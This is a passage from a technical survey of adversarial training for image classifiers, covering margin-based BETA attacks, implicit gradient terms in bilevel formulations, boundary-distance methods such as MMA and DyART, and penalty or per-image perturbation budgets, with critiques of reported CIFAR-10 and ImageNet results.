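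For adversarial training, this replacement can give the wrong perturbation. Suppose the training loss is $\cos\delta$ and the attacker wants to maximise it. The attacker's best choice is $\delta=0$, where the loss is 1, but the gradient is also zero at $\delta=\pi$, where the loss is −1. The new problem minimises the training loss over all points with zero gradient, so its solution is $\delta=\pi$, the perturbation that helps the classifier most. The new problem also sets no limits on $\delta$. When a worst-case perturbation is at the edge of the attacker's budget, the gradient there is generally nonzero, so the new problem excludes it. The paper uses adversarial training only as motivation and runs its experiments on synthetic problems and data cleaning.

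### Access, cost and guarantees

None of the guarantees covers the usual attack on a deep network, which has a hard budget and many separate local optima. The more useful differences between the methods are how much access to the attacker they need and how much computation each weight update takes.

| Method | Required access to the attacker | Main cost of an update | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
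| FAST-BAT | Gradient and mixed derivatives of the objective | A few passes through the network | Stationary point, if the gradient bias vanishes |
| SIGD | Limits and second derivatives | An accurate attack and a linear system | Stationary limit points for a strongly convex attack; a rate only with further convexity |
| DS-BLO | Limits and second derivatives | An accurate attack and a linear system | Goldstein stationary point of the problem with noise, for a strongly convex attack |
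| LeGo-BiO | Returned perturbations only | $d+1$ attacks for $d$ weights | Stationary point up to attack error, without active limits |
| Learned attacker | An objective for training the attacker network | One or two input gradients and an update of the attacker | None |
| Unrolling | Every step of the attack | The attack and a backward pass through it | Exact gradient for that attack where it is differentiable |
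| Penalty methods | Gradients of the objective | Updates of two perturbations per image | Stationary point of the penalised problem, under strong convexity or the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality |

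## What changes when the attacker aims at errors and the defender at a smooth loss?

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker maximised the defender's cross-entropy, sometimes with a penalty added. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is the wrong objective, because an attacker wants the classifier to make mistakes and a perturbation that maximises the cross-entropy need not cause one. They keep the cross-entropy for the defender and give the attacker a different objective under the same fixed budget, so the problem no longer reduces to min-max training.

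### Why an upper bound suits only the defender

Both sides care about the classification error, which is 1 if the classifier gives its highest score to a wrong class and 0 otherwise. Gradient methods can't optimise it directly, because it is flat everywhere except where it jumps. Ordinary training therefore minimises a smooth loss that bounds the error from above. When the classifier is wrong, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Dividing the cross-entropy by $\log 2$ therefore gives an upper bound on the error. For example, a classifier with an average cross-entropy of 0.1 is wrong on at most about 14% of the images.

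An attacker who maximises an upper bound has no such assurance, because the bound can rise while the error stays at 0. Suppose there are three classes, the first is the true one, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations:

| Scores after the attack | Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Best wrong score minus true score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.356 | 1.033 | −0.1 | Correct |
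| (1, 1.1, −5) | 0.474 | 0.746 | +0.1 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy picks the first perturbation, which fails to fool the classifier. The cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, and that probability can be lower when two wrong classes each score just below the true class than when one wrong class scores above it.

With $K$ classes, the classifier can be wrong at any loss above $\log 2$ and right at any loss below $\log K$. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a loss between 0.693 and 2.303 can therefore come from either a right or a wrong answer. For 100 classes, the range extends to 4.605. Robey and colleagues make the same point with a pair of examples in which the loss on the correct answer grows without limit as classes are added, while the loss on the wrong answer stays near $\log 2$.

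With two classes, the range is empty and the conflict disappears, because the cross-entropy always rises as the wrong class's lead grows. Changing the attacker's loss can still make the search easier. Robey and colleagues mention work by Mianjy and Arora on two-class problems, in which the attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy and training has convergence guarantees.

Robey and colleagues also give a complete example with a linear classifier that takes two input values and gives three classes the scores $(-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$. The input is $(0, -1)$, so the scores are $(1, 0, 0)$ and the classifier correctly picks the first class. Within a Euclidean budget of 0.8, the perturbation that maximises the cross-entropy is $(0, 0.8)$. It lowers the first class's score to 0.2 and leaves the others at 0, so the classifier is still correct, with a loss of 0.970. The perturbation $(0.566, 0.566)$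 gives the scores $(0.434, -0.566, 0.566)$, so the classifier wrongly picks the third class, but the loss is only 0.920.

This example depends on the choice of norm, because with a maximum-norm budget of 0.8 both attackers can choose the corner $(0.8, 0.8)$ and succeed. But the conflict can also arise under the maximum norm. For example, a classifier with one input value could have scores that change linearly from $(1, 0.8, 0.9)$ at one limit of the budget to $(1, 1.1, -5)$ at the other. At the unaltered input, halfway between, the scores are $(1, 0.95, -2.05)$ and the classifier is right. The cross-entropy is 1.002 at the first limit and 0.746 at the second, so maximising it again misses the error, which occurs at the second limit.

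### The margin attack

For each wrong class $j$, Robey and colleagues define the negative margin as the score of that class minus the score of the true class:

$$M_j(\theta, x+\delta) = f_\theta(x+\delta)_j - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y.$$

The attacker maximises the largest of these margins, and the defender minimises the cross-entropy at the resulting perturbation. In the bilevel problem, $\ell_{\text{tr}}$ is therefore still the cross-entropy, and the attack objective becomes

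$$\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,\delta) = -\max_{j\ne y} M_j(\theta, x+\delta).$$

Their main proposition is that a perturbation that solves this lower-level problem also maximises the classification error. If the largest margin is positive, some wrong class outscores the true one at $x+\delta^*$, so the attack has succeeded. If it is negative, the true class scores highest under every allowed perturbation, so no adversarial example exists. If it is zero, the true class ties with a wrong one at $x+\delta^*$, and the outcome depends on how the classifier breaks the tie.

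A perturbation that solves the margin problem also solves the error problem, but the reverse need not hold, although Robey and colleagues call the two problems equivalent. Any perturbation that fools the classifier maximizes the classification error, while the margin attack chooses the one that gives a wrong class the largest lead. This choice affects training because two perturbations that both cause an error can have different cross-entropies.

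To find $\delta^*$, they propose an attack called BETA, for "best targeted attack". For one image it works as follows:

1. For each wrong class, draw a random starting perturbation from the allowed set.
2. Take $T$ gradient steps that raise the margin of that class, projecting back onto the allowed set after each step. Any standard optimiser will do, such as Adam or RMSprop, which both adapt the step size separately for each input value.
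3. Compare the final margins and return the perturbation with the largest one.

The maximum over classes has a kink wherever the leading rival changes, and running a separate attack for each class avoids these kinks. As Robey and colleagues acknowledge, attacks on several target classes at once already existed, and earlier researchers had found that they estimate robustness more accurately. Robey and colleagues added the argument for general classifiers and used such an attack in training.

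BETA training, or BETA-AT, runs the attack on each sampled image, computes the cross-entropy at the perturbed image and updates the weights with its gradient. The amount of computation grows with the number of classes. With ten classes and ten steps, BETA needs 90 attack steps per image, while PGD needs ten. Including the weight update, that is about 91 forward and backward passes instead of 11, or roughly eight times as many. With 100 classes, the ratio would be about 90. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, acknowledges that BETA discards all but one of the perturbations it computes, and describes the extra computation as a tradeoff for reduced robust overfitting and simpler evaluation.

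An appendix to the paper offers a variant that uses all the perturbations, weighting the cross-entropy at each one in proportion to $e^{\mu M_j}$ so that targets with nearly equal margins contribute nearly equally. This smoothing replaces the attacker's objective with an upper bound, not a lower bound as Robey and colleagues say. The smoothed maximum, $\frac{1}{\mu}\log\sum_{j\ne y} e^{\mu M_j}$, can exceed the true maximum by up to $\log(K-1)/\mu$. The smoothing doesn't affect the targeted attacks, but the smoothed value can be positive when no adversarial example exists.

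### What min-max training still guarantees

Robey and colleagues also claim that training on perturbations that maximise the cross-entropy "does not guarantee any improvement in robustness". That is too strong if the attack is exact. Whenever an adversarial example exists, the cross-entropy at that example is at least $\log 2$, so the largest cross-entropy within the budget must be at least $\log 2$ too. It doesn't matter that the maximum may occur at some other perturbation. If $\delta^*$ is the solution to the margin problem, then

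$$\log 2\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{an adversarial example exists}] \;\le\; \ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta, x+\delta^*, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Both training objectives therefore bound the robust error from above, and the bilevel one is tighter. In the three-class example, the bilevel loss is 0.746 and the min-max loss is 1.033. If min-max training lowered its loss below 0.693, neither perturbation could fool the classifier.

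The argument against cross-entropy is stronger for testing than for training. A test that uses it can miss an error even with an exact attack. The harm in training is less direct. Min-max training first works on the perturbation with scores $(1, 0.9, 0.9)$, which the classifier already gets right, and turns to the one that causes an error only once that one has the larger loss. How much this matters in a real network depends on how often the two attackers choose different perturbations, which the theory doesn't predict.

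### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. They compared BETA training with PGD training and with TRADES, which penalises differences between the network's predictions on the unaltered and perturbed images. For each method, they tested the weights that did best on held-out validation images ("best") and the weights from the end of training ("last"). The numbers after the method names are attack steps during training. APGD is the version of PGD with automatic step sizes that AutoAttack uses.

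| Training | Standard, best / last | APGD, best / last | 10-step BETA, best / last | 40-step PGD, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.71% / 83.21% | 44.36% / 42.62% | 43.64% / 40.21% | 45.91% / 39.45% |
| TRADES-10 | 81.64% / 81.42% | 43.34% / 41.33% | 44.31% / 40.97% | 47.76% / 42.92% |
| BETA-AT-5 | 87.02% / 86.67% | 41.44% / 41.02% | 42.62% / 42.61% | 43.94% / 42.56% |
| BETA-AT-10 | 85.37% / 85.30% | 44.32% / 44.12% | 44.54% / 44.36% | 45.22% / 45.00% |
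| BETA-AT-20 | 82.11% / 81.72% | 45.27% / 45.25% | 46.91% / 45.90% | 49.20% / 48.70% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA training is about as robust as PGD training. Its robust accuracy is 0.69 points lower under PGD, 0.90 points higher under BETA and almost equal under APGD, while its standard accuracy is 1.66 points higher. Twenty-step BETA training is more robust than PGD training under all three attacks, but only by 0.91 points under APGD. Its standard accuracy is 1.60 points lower than that of PGD training, and it needs about 16 times the computation.

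The two methods differ much more at their last checkpoints. Between the best and last checkpoints, robust accuracy under 40-step PGD falls by 6.46 points with PGD training and by 0.22 points with ten-step BETA training. This late decline, called robust overfitting, typically begins shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from giving the attacker the wrong objective, and that correcting the objective is enough to remove it. Robust overfitting nearly disappeared in their BETA runs, but the proposed cause is harder to accept. A mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error should already hurt robustness on the training images. Yet in the CIFAR-10 curves of *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), robust error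 on the training images continues to fall while performance on the test images worsens. The robustness the network learns on the training images doesn't carry over to new ones.

The same paper finds that overfitting is much milder at a budget of 2/255 than at larger budgets, although the loss is the same. This could be because a small budget leaves less room for the two attackers' perturbations to differ. But other researchers explain overfitting without involving the attacker's loss, for example by pointing to noisy labels. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) attributes overfitting in a related form of training mainly to statistical error, which arises because the training set is only a sample of the data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can need far more labelled data than standard learning, and cites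 explanations based on the stability and dynamics of training.

The experiment also changes both the attack objective and the number of starting points per image, which is nine in BETA training and one in PGD training. The paper doesn't report two controls that could help separate these effects. The first is PGD training with nine restarts, keeping the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy. If overfitting disappeared there too, the more thorough search would be a better explanation than the margin. The second control would run nine targeted attacks but use cross-entropy to choose among the resulting perturbations.

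Reviewers of an earlier submission objected that testing on one dataset and one architecture was too little evidence. In *A message to the AC*, a set of draft replies, Robey and colleagues answer that well-known papers on adversarial training had used similar experiments, and stress that they claim only to show empirically that robust overfitting is eliminated. The chapter on BETA in Robey's thesis reports the same results, with no further datasets.

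Some of the numbers also look odd. The last checkpoint of PGD training has a robust accuracy of 42.62% under APGD but 39.45% under 40-step PGD, although APGD is meant to be the stronger attack. From the best checkpoint to the last, accuracy falls by only 1.74 points under APGD, about a quarter of the fall under PGD. Accuracy falls less with BETA training under both attacks, but how much less depends heavily on the attack. With a validation set and early stopping, most of this advantage disappears, and PGD training gives similar robustness with about an eighth of the computation.

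### How close BETA comes to an exact attack

BETA is more convincing as a way of testing classifiers. Robey and colleagues ran it on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, with 30 steps per target and no restarts. The robust accuracies it measured were 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than AutoAttack's, a difference of at most 17 images in a test set of 10,000. For the top model, BETA gave 70.78% and AutoAttack 70.69%. BETA was about five times faster on average.

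This supports the choice of a margin objective, but AutoAttack already had one in its component APGD-T, which targets one wrong class at a time and maximises a rescaled difference of scores. With the same 30 steps and no restarts, APGD-T gave a robust accuracy equal to or slightly below BETA's on all nine models. BETA's advantages are simplicity and speed. In the draft replies, Robey and colleagues say it is more than 4.5 times faster than APGD-T.

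The proposition requires the largest margin anywhere within the budget, but gradient steps may not find it because a neural network's margin, like its cross-entropy, can have many separate peaks. BETA can therefore end with a negative margin even when an adversarial example exists elsewhere within the budget. One reviewer raised this objection. Robey and colleagues agreed that none of these attack problems can be solved to global optimality for deep networks, but replied that the proposition concerns which problem to solve and that no other common training method has such a guarantee either.

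In Robey and colleagues' own results, the gap is sometimes noticeable. The best checkpoint of twenty-step BETA training has a robust accuracy of 46.91% under ten-step BETA but 45.27% under APGD. So for at least 1.64% of the test images, APGD found an adversarial example and BETA didn't. They didn't test their BETA-trained networks with the full AutoAttack ensemble, so the true robust accuracy may be lower still.

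The margin has an advantage even when the attacker doesn't find the global maximum, because it always ranks a perturbation that fools the classifier above one that doesn't. Cross-entropy can rank them the other way round, as in the three-class example. BETA may fail to find an adversarial example, but if it finds one, it will never discard it for a perturbation that leaves the answer correct.

### The implicit term in BETA training

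BETA training leaves out the implicit term, which can be nonzero because the two objectives differ. In terms of the margins, the cross-entropy is

$$\ell_{\text{tr}} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{M_j}\Big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{tr}} = \sum_{j\ne y}p_j\,\nabla_\delta M_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $j$ at the perturbed image. Let $j^*$ be the wrong class with the largest margin. The attacker maximises $M_{j^*}$, so the earlier argument for min-max training removes its contribution, provided that the perturbation is optimal and changes smoothly with the weights. What remains is

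$$\left(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\sum_{j\ne y,\,j^*}p_j\,\nabla_\delta M_j.$$

The implicit term therefore depends on the probability the network assigns to classes other than the true one and the attacker's target. With two classes there are no others, so the term is zero. It is also likely to be small if the network splits nearly all the probability between two classes.

The implicit term can be substantial, as the linear classifier with two input values shows. Changing the third score from $x_1$ to $1.1x_1$ makes the third class the attacker's clear target. Under the Euclidean budget of 0.8, the best perturbation is then $(0.592, 0.538)$, and the three classes have probabilities of 0.391, 0.136 and 0.473. If the perturbation stays fixed, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the weight 1.1 is 0.280. The implicit term is −0.070, so the correct derivative is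 0.210, which the training loop would overestimate by a third.

With a maximum-norm budget of the same size, the perturbation would stay at the corner $(0.8, 0.8)$ and the implicit term would be zero. Robey and colleagues used the maximum norm in their experiments, so the omission matters only to the extent that some colour values stop short of their limits and some probability goes to other classes. They report neither quantity, so it is unclear how much the omission affects their results.

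They also describe the formulation behind FAST-BAT as only "pseudo-bilevel", because its lower-level objective depends on a random starting point as well as the weights. This objection seems minor, since the upper level can average over starting points just as it averages over images. FAST-BAT at least includes a small part of the attacker's response in its weight update, whereas BETA training includes none. Robey's thesis lists a convergence analysis of BETA and more sophisticated bilevel algorithms as future work.

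## What if the size of the perturbation is not fixed in advance?

Most of the training methods discussed so far fix one budget in advance and apply it to every image. The lower-level problem can instead determine the size of the perturbation as well as its direction. The attacker might look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, incur a penalty based on the size of each perturbation, or have a different limit for each image.

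### What a single budget asks for

For a linear classifier, the effect of a single budget has an exact formula. Suppose the classifier gives an input $x$ the score $w^\top x$ and predicts the class $y=+1$ or $-1$ from its sign. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, build their training methods on this formula. Under a maximum-norm budget, the worst perturbation lowers the score in favour of the true class to

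$$y\,w^\top x - \epsilon\,\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Every example loses the same amount. With weights $(2, 1)$ and a budget of 0.5, that amount is 1.5. A positive example at $(1, 1)$ drops from 3 to 1.5 and stays correct, but one at $(0.2, 0.2)$ drops from 0.6 to −0.9. Larger weights don't help, because they scale both terms. The boundary itself has to move away from the second example, and if examples of the other class lie just behind it, the classifier starts to get those wrong.

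Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that common budgets make this conflict unavoidable. In their example, a perturbation of about 8/255 makes a CIFAR-10 bird resemble a deer. A classifier that labeled everything within that distance of the original image a bird would mislabel such deer at test time. But their evidence is a set of altered photographs, which doesn't establish that real photographs of two classes come this close.

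An experiment by Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, suggests that training with a larger budget can also worsen generalisation. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of 0.01 and 0.03 (about 8/255) and attacked both with a budget of 0.01. Robust accuracy was 99.96% and 99.16%, respectively, on the training images, and 69.79% and 66.04% on the test images. Both networks fit the training images almost perfectly at this smaller budget, so most of the drop in test accuracy came from worse generalisation.

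More recent results show how much a larger uniform budget can reduce standard accuracy. The fast training method in *SORA* (2026) gives a standard accuracy of 87.85% on CIFAR-10 with a training budget of 4/255, 79.90% with 8/255 and 67.66% with 16/255. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), raising the budget to 10/255 late in training cut one method's standard accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%, while its accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%. Training can also fail completely, as in *MMA Training* by Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), where PGD training with a budget of 24/255 gave a standard accuracy of 10.90%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Raising the budget gradually over the first 50 passes through the data increased this to 58.36%.

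### The smallest perturbation that causes an error

Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, formulate two versions of the attacker's problem. In the first, the attacker seeks the perturbation with the largest effect within a size limit. In the second, the attacker seeks the smallest perturbation whose effect reaches a set level. They consider the second harder to solve because the set of perturbations that do enough damage usually has no explicit description. In both versions, the attacker alters the training data at the upper level and the learner refits its model at the lower level, which is the reverse of the order in adversarial training.

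Their case study is convex clustering, which groups data points by solving a convex problem. They do not train a defended classifier. In one example, the points 0, 2, 10 and 14 form two pairs. Zheng and Li prove that the point at 10 can move anywhere between 8.8 and about 22.7 without changing the pairs. An attacker who can only move this point to the left must therefore move it by at least 1.2 to change them.

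For a classifier, let $M(\theta,\delta)$ be the largest negative margin at $x+\delta$, which is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the true class. The smallest successful perturbation has length

$$d(\theta) = \min_{\delta}\|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad M(\theta,\delta)\ge 0.$$

This is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, where a wrong class scores the same as the true one. Researchers often call it the margin, but "boundary distance" avoids confusion with differences between scores, which are also called margins.

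A perfect attack with budget $\epsilon$ fools the classifier on any input whose boundary distance is below $\epsilon$, so these distances determine robust accuracy at every budget. But as a training objective, the distance differs from the loss at a fixed budget because it does not depend on how confident the classifier is. In the linear example, the distances are 1 and 0.2, and multiplying all the weights by ten changes neither.

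### How the distance changes with the weights

The attack objective $\|\delta\|$ doesn't contain the weights, which enter only through the condition that the perturbation must cause an error. If the defender's loss is $-\|\delta^*\|$, the direct term is therefore zero and the implicit term is the whole gradient. Danskin's theorem doesn't apply, because the set of allowed perturbations now depends on the weights. The gradient still has a short formula. For the Euclidean norm, the derivation goes like this:

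1. As the weights change, the smallest successful perturbation stays on the boundary, so $M(\theta,\delta^*(\theta))=0$. Differentiating gives
$$\nabla_\theta M + \left(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta M = 0.$$
2. The shortest route to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so $\delta^*/\|\delta^*\|_2 = \nabla_\delta M/\|\nabla_\delta M\|_2$.
3. The length of $\delta^*$ changes at the rate $(d\delta^*/d\theta)^\top\delta^*/\|\delta^*\|_2$. Substituting the first two results gives
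$$\nabla d(\theta) = -\frac{\nabla_\theta M(\theta,\delta^*)}{\|\nabla_\delta M(\theta,\delta^*)\|_2}.$$

The numerator measures how quickly a change in the weights lowers the wrong class's lead at the boundary point. The denominator measures how steeply that lead varies with the input. When the lead varies slowly, a small change in the scores moves the boundary a long way.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, prove the corresponding formula for other norms, including the maximum norm, where the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute slopes. At the nearest boundary point, every colour value with a nonzero slope has changed by the full distance. Otherwise the attacker could change that value further without increasing the largest change, and reach the boundary within a smaller distance. All these values move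 together when the distance changes, so their absolute slopes add up.

We can check this with the score $wx+b$, where $w=2$ and $b=-1$, and a positive example at $x=1$. The boundary is at $x=0.5$, so the distance is 0.5. The derivative of the score with respect to $w$ at the boundary point is 0.5, and dividing it by the slope of 2 gives 0.25 as the derivative of the distance with respect to $w$. Differentiating the distance $1+b/w$ directly gives the same result. Without $b$, as in the earlier one-weight classifier, the boundary stays at zero and a larger positive weight leaves the distance unchanged.

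Ding and colleagues had derived a similar formula for smooth norms, but the printed version lacks the minus sign and would give −0.25 in this example. Their practical advice to increase the distance by lowering the loss at the boundary point is still correct.

The formula requires the nearest boundary point to move smoothly. When another part of the boundary becomes closer, the nearest point can jump to a very different image. Xu and colleagues note that the formula still holds for a point that is only locally nearest, which is usually the best a search can find.

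### Training to increase the distance

Ding and colleagues use the boundary distance to explain what fixed-budget training does. If the budget is smaller than an example's distance, lowering the worst negative margin raises a lower bound on the distance. If the budget is larger, training lowers the negative margin at a point beyond the boundary, and the boundary may move closer to the example. Suppose the negative margin along one direction is $4\delta-0.8$, so the boundary is at 0.2. If an update changes it to $2\delta-0.2$, the negative margin at a budget of 1 falls from 3.2 to 1.8, but the boundary moves in to 0.1.

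Xu and colleagues measured how often a training update moves the decision boundary closer to CIFAR-10 images. They applied one update of PGD training with a budget of 8/255 to each of two partly trained networks. Of the correctly classified images within 8/255 of the boundary, 28.8% ended up closer to it in one network and 29.4% in the other, even though the update was computed on those same images. All the images in a batch share the same weights, so some conflict of this kind is probably unavoidable.

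The method of Ding and colleagues, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, aims to increase the distance of every correctly classified image up to a ceiling $d_{\max}$. One training step works as follows:

1. Separate the images that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
2. For each correct image, run PGD with the perturbation length stored from its last visit. Then search along the direction found until the perturbed image is on a slightly smoothed version of the boundary.
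3. Store the new length, and keep the boundary image for training only if the length is below $d_{\max}$.
4. Update the weights with the cross-entropy on the boundary images and on the unaltered ones. For correctly classified images, the boundary version counts twice as much as the unaltered one.

The cross-entropy is a convenient substitute for the distance, but its gradient is different. On the smoothed boundary, the true class has a probability of exactly one half, so the cross-entropy gradient is half the gradient of the smoothed negative margin. It lacks the distance gradient's division by the input slope, so MMA gives relatively too much weight to images whose scores change steeply. Xu and colleagues criticise MMA for not following the distance gradient.

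Their own method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), keeps the division. It adds $e^{-\alpha d}/\alpha$ to the ordinary loss for each image whose distance $d$ is below a cutoff. The exponential is meant to give priority to the most vulnerable images, but with the main CIFAR-10 settings, $\alpha=3$ and a cutoff of 16/255, an image on the boundary counts only 21% more than one at the cutoff. In separate runs with a different normalisation layer and $\alpha=8$, removing this priority lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 from 50.03% to 49.65% and standard accuracy from 85.64% to 83.85%. The priority seems to help standard accuracy more than robustness.

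Xu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, using AutoAttack at five maximum-norm budgets:

| Training | Standard | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.65% | 79.08% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 74.24% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 26.45% | 13.78% |
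| DyART | 85.55% | 79.21% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |

Under a stronger attack, MMA does worse than PGD training at every budget. Ding and colleagues had reported better results for MMA when they tested it with a combination of direct PGD attacks and attacks transferred from other networks. In their tests, MMA with a ceiling of 32/255 had 84.36% standard accuracy, 47.18% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 18.91% at 16/255. PGD training at 8/255 had 85.14%, 46.47% and 12.33% on the same three measures. The comparisons also use different training settings, so the stronger attack may not fully explain the reversal.

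DyART has almost the same standard accuracy as PGD training and higher robust accuracy at all five budgets. Its lead grows from 0.13 points at 2/255 to 4.67 points at 16/255. These 2023 results use no extra training data. With generated images added, DyART reached 93.69% standard accuracy and 63.89% robust accuracy at 8/255. The leading robust accuracies on RobustBench are about ten points higher.

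### A price instead of a limit

In Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, the attacker may choose any perturbation but pays for its size. With a squared Euclidean cost, the robust loss for one example is

$$\phi_\lambda(\theta)=\max_\delta\Big[\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\delta)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2\Big].$$

If the loss curves upwards by at most $L$ in $\delta$, a penalty weight $\lambda$ above $L$ makes the penalized loss strongly concave, and gradient ascent finds its single maximum quickly. The slopes of ReLU networks jump, so no $\lambda$ is large enough for them, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for these networks is NP-hard in general. They recommend smooth activation functions instead. Even with these, the guarantee holds only when $\lambda$ is large enough, which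 limits it to small or moderate perturbations.

The defender minimises $\phi_\lambda$, so the penalty appears at both levels, the game is zero-sum and the implicit term vanishes. If the defender counted only the training loss, whose slope at the best perturbation is $\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{tr}}=\lambda\delta^*$, this term would be left over:

$$\left(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\lambda\delta^* = \nabla_\theta\Big(\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta^*(\theta)\|_2^2\Big).$$

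The implicit term in that version of the game is thus the gradient of what the attacker pays.

With a penalty, the size of the perturbation also varies between examples. Sinha and colleagues show that the penalty corresponds to a limit on the average size of the perturbations over the data, as measured by the penalty function, so the attacker can perturb some examples more than others to do the most damage. With the logistic loss, $\lambda=1$ and a score that falls by the size of the perturbation, an example with a score of 0.5 moves by 0.5, to the decision boundary, while an example with a score of 4 moves by only 0.018.

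On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues compared their method with single-step, iterated and PGD training at a matching perturbation size. All the methods had at least 99% standard accuracy. Theirs was more robust to small perturbations but did worse than other methods against attacks that allowed large ones. With the penalty they put on perturbation size, the attack problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. They also derive an upper bound on the worst average loss when the data shift by a limited amount, but the bound doesn't show whether a particular image has an adversarial example. The experiment is mainly of historical interest now, since handwritten digits are much easier to defend than colour photographs.

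### A separate budget for each image

Balaji and colleagues give each training image its own budget and adjust it once per pass through the data. After a few passes with a budget of 8/255 for every image, the method works like this:

1. Attack the image with PGD at 1.9 levels above its stored budget. If the attack fails, propose the larger budget.
2. If it succeeds, attack again at the stored budget. Keep that budget if the attack fails, and otherwise propose one that is 1.9 levels smaller.
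3. Move the stored budget a tenth of the way towards the proposal, so it changes by at most 0.19 levels per pass.
4. Train on a PGD perturbation within the updated budget. If the network already misclassifies the unaltered image, train on that image without a perturbation.

The average budget in their experiments settled at around 11/255, above the usual 8/255, although the budgets of some images fell below 8/255.

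Cheng and colleagues start each image's perturbation budget at zero and raise it when the attack fails, up to a maximum of 8/255. They also soften the label as the budget grows, because they argue that the classifier should not be fully confident about a heavily altered image. At the maximum budget, about 31% of the label's weight goes to a random distribution over the classes.

Cheng and colleagues write the budget as the smallest one at which an attack succeeds, so it depends on the weights. Taken literally, this is a poor training objective. With two classes and unsoftened labels, the attack on a correctly classified example just reaches the boundary, so the worst loss within the budget is always $\log 2$ and the full gradient is zero. In the example with $w=2$ and $b=-1$, the direct derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is −0.25, and the implicit term of +0.25 cancels it. Training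 makes progress because it holds the budget fixed while it updates the weights, which leaves out the attacker's response. The direct term then pushes the boundary away from the example, much as in MMA.

The results from Balaji and colleagues show large gains in standard accuracy at a test budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy in the table is under PGD with 1,000 steps:

| Dataset and network | Standard, fixed budget | Standard, own budgets | Robust, fixed budget | Robust, own budgets |
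|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |

Balaji and colleagues report two figures for the standard accuracy, 91.34% and 90.67%, with identical robust accuracies, so the exact gain is uncertain. On CIFAR-10, their method gave a better combination of standard and robust accuracy than networks trained at any fixed budget from 1/255 to 8/255, so a smaller uniform budget would probably not have done as well.

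Cheng and colleagues reported much higher accuracies, 93.48% standard and 73.38% robust under 20-step PGD. The same network had 61.88% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 11.5% of the test images. A second version scored above 71% under both attacks, but its training loss included a score difference similar to the one in the Carlini–Wagner attack. They didn't test either network with AutoAttack, which appeared the same year. Robust accuracies above 70% would be competitive even on today's leaderboard, so these results more likely reflect weak attacks than a lasting advance. In their comparison on a smaller network, individual budgets without softened labels did not significantly improve robust accuracy.

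### Do flexible budgets give up on hard images?

A flexible budget could raise standard accuracy simply by no longer protecting the images that are hardest to defend. The ImageNet results of Balaji and colleagues are consistent with this. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and their fixed-budget network trained at 16/255. The attacks pushed each image towards a randomly chosen class, with these results for ResNet-50:

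| Training | Standard | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| Own budget for each image | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

Individual budgets help against small perturbations and hurt against large ones. A network trained with a smaller fixed budget might show a similar pattern, but the ImageNet experiment doesn't include one for comparison.

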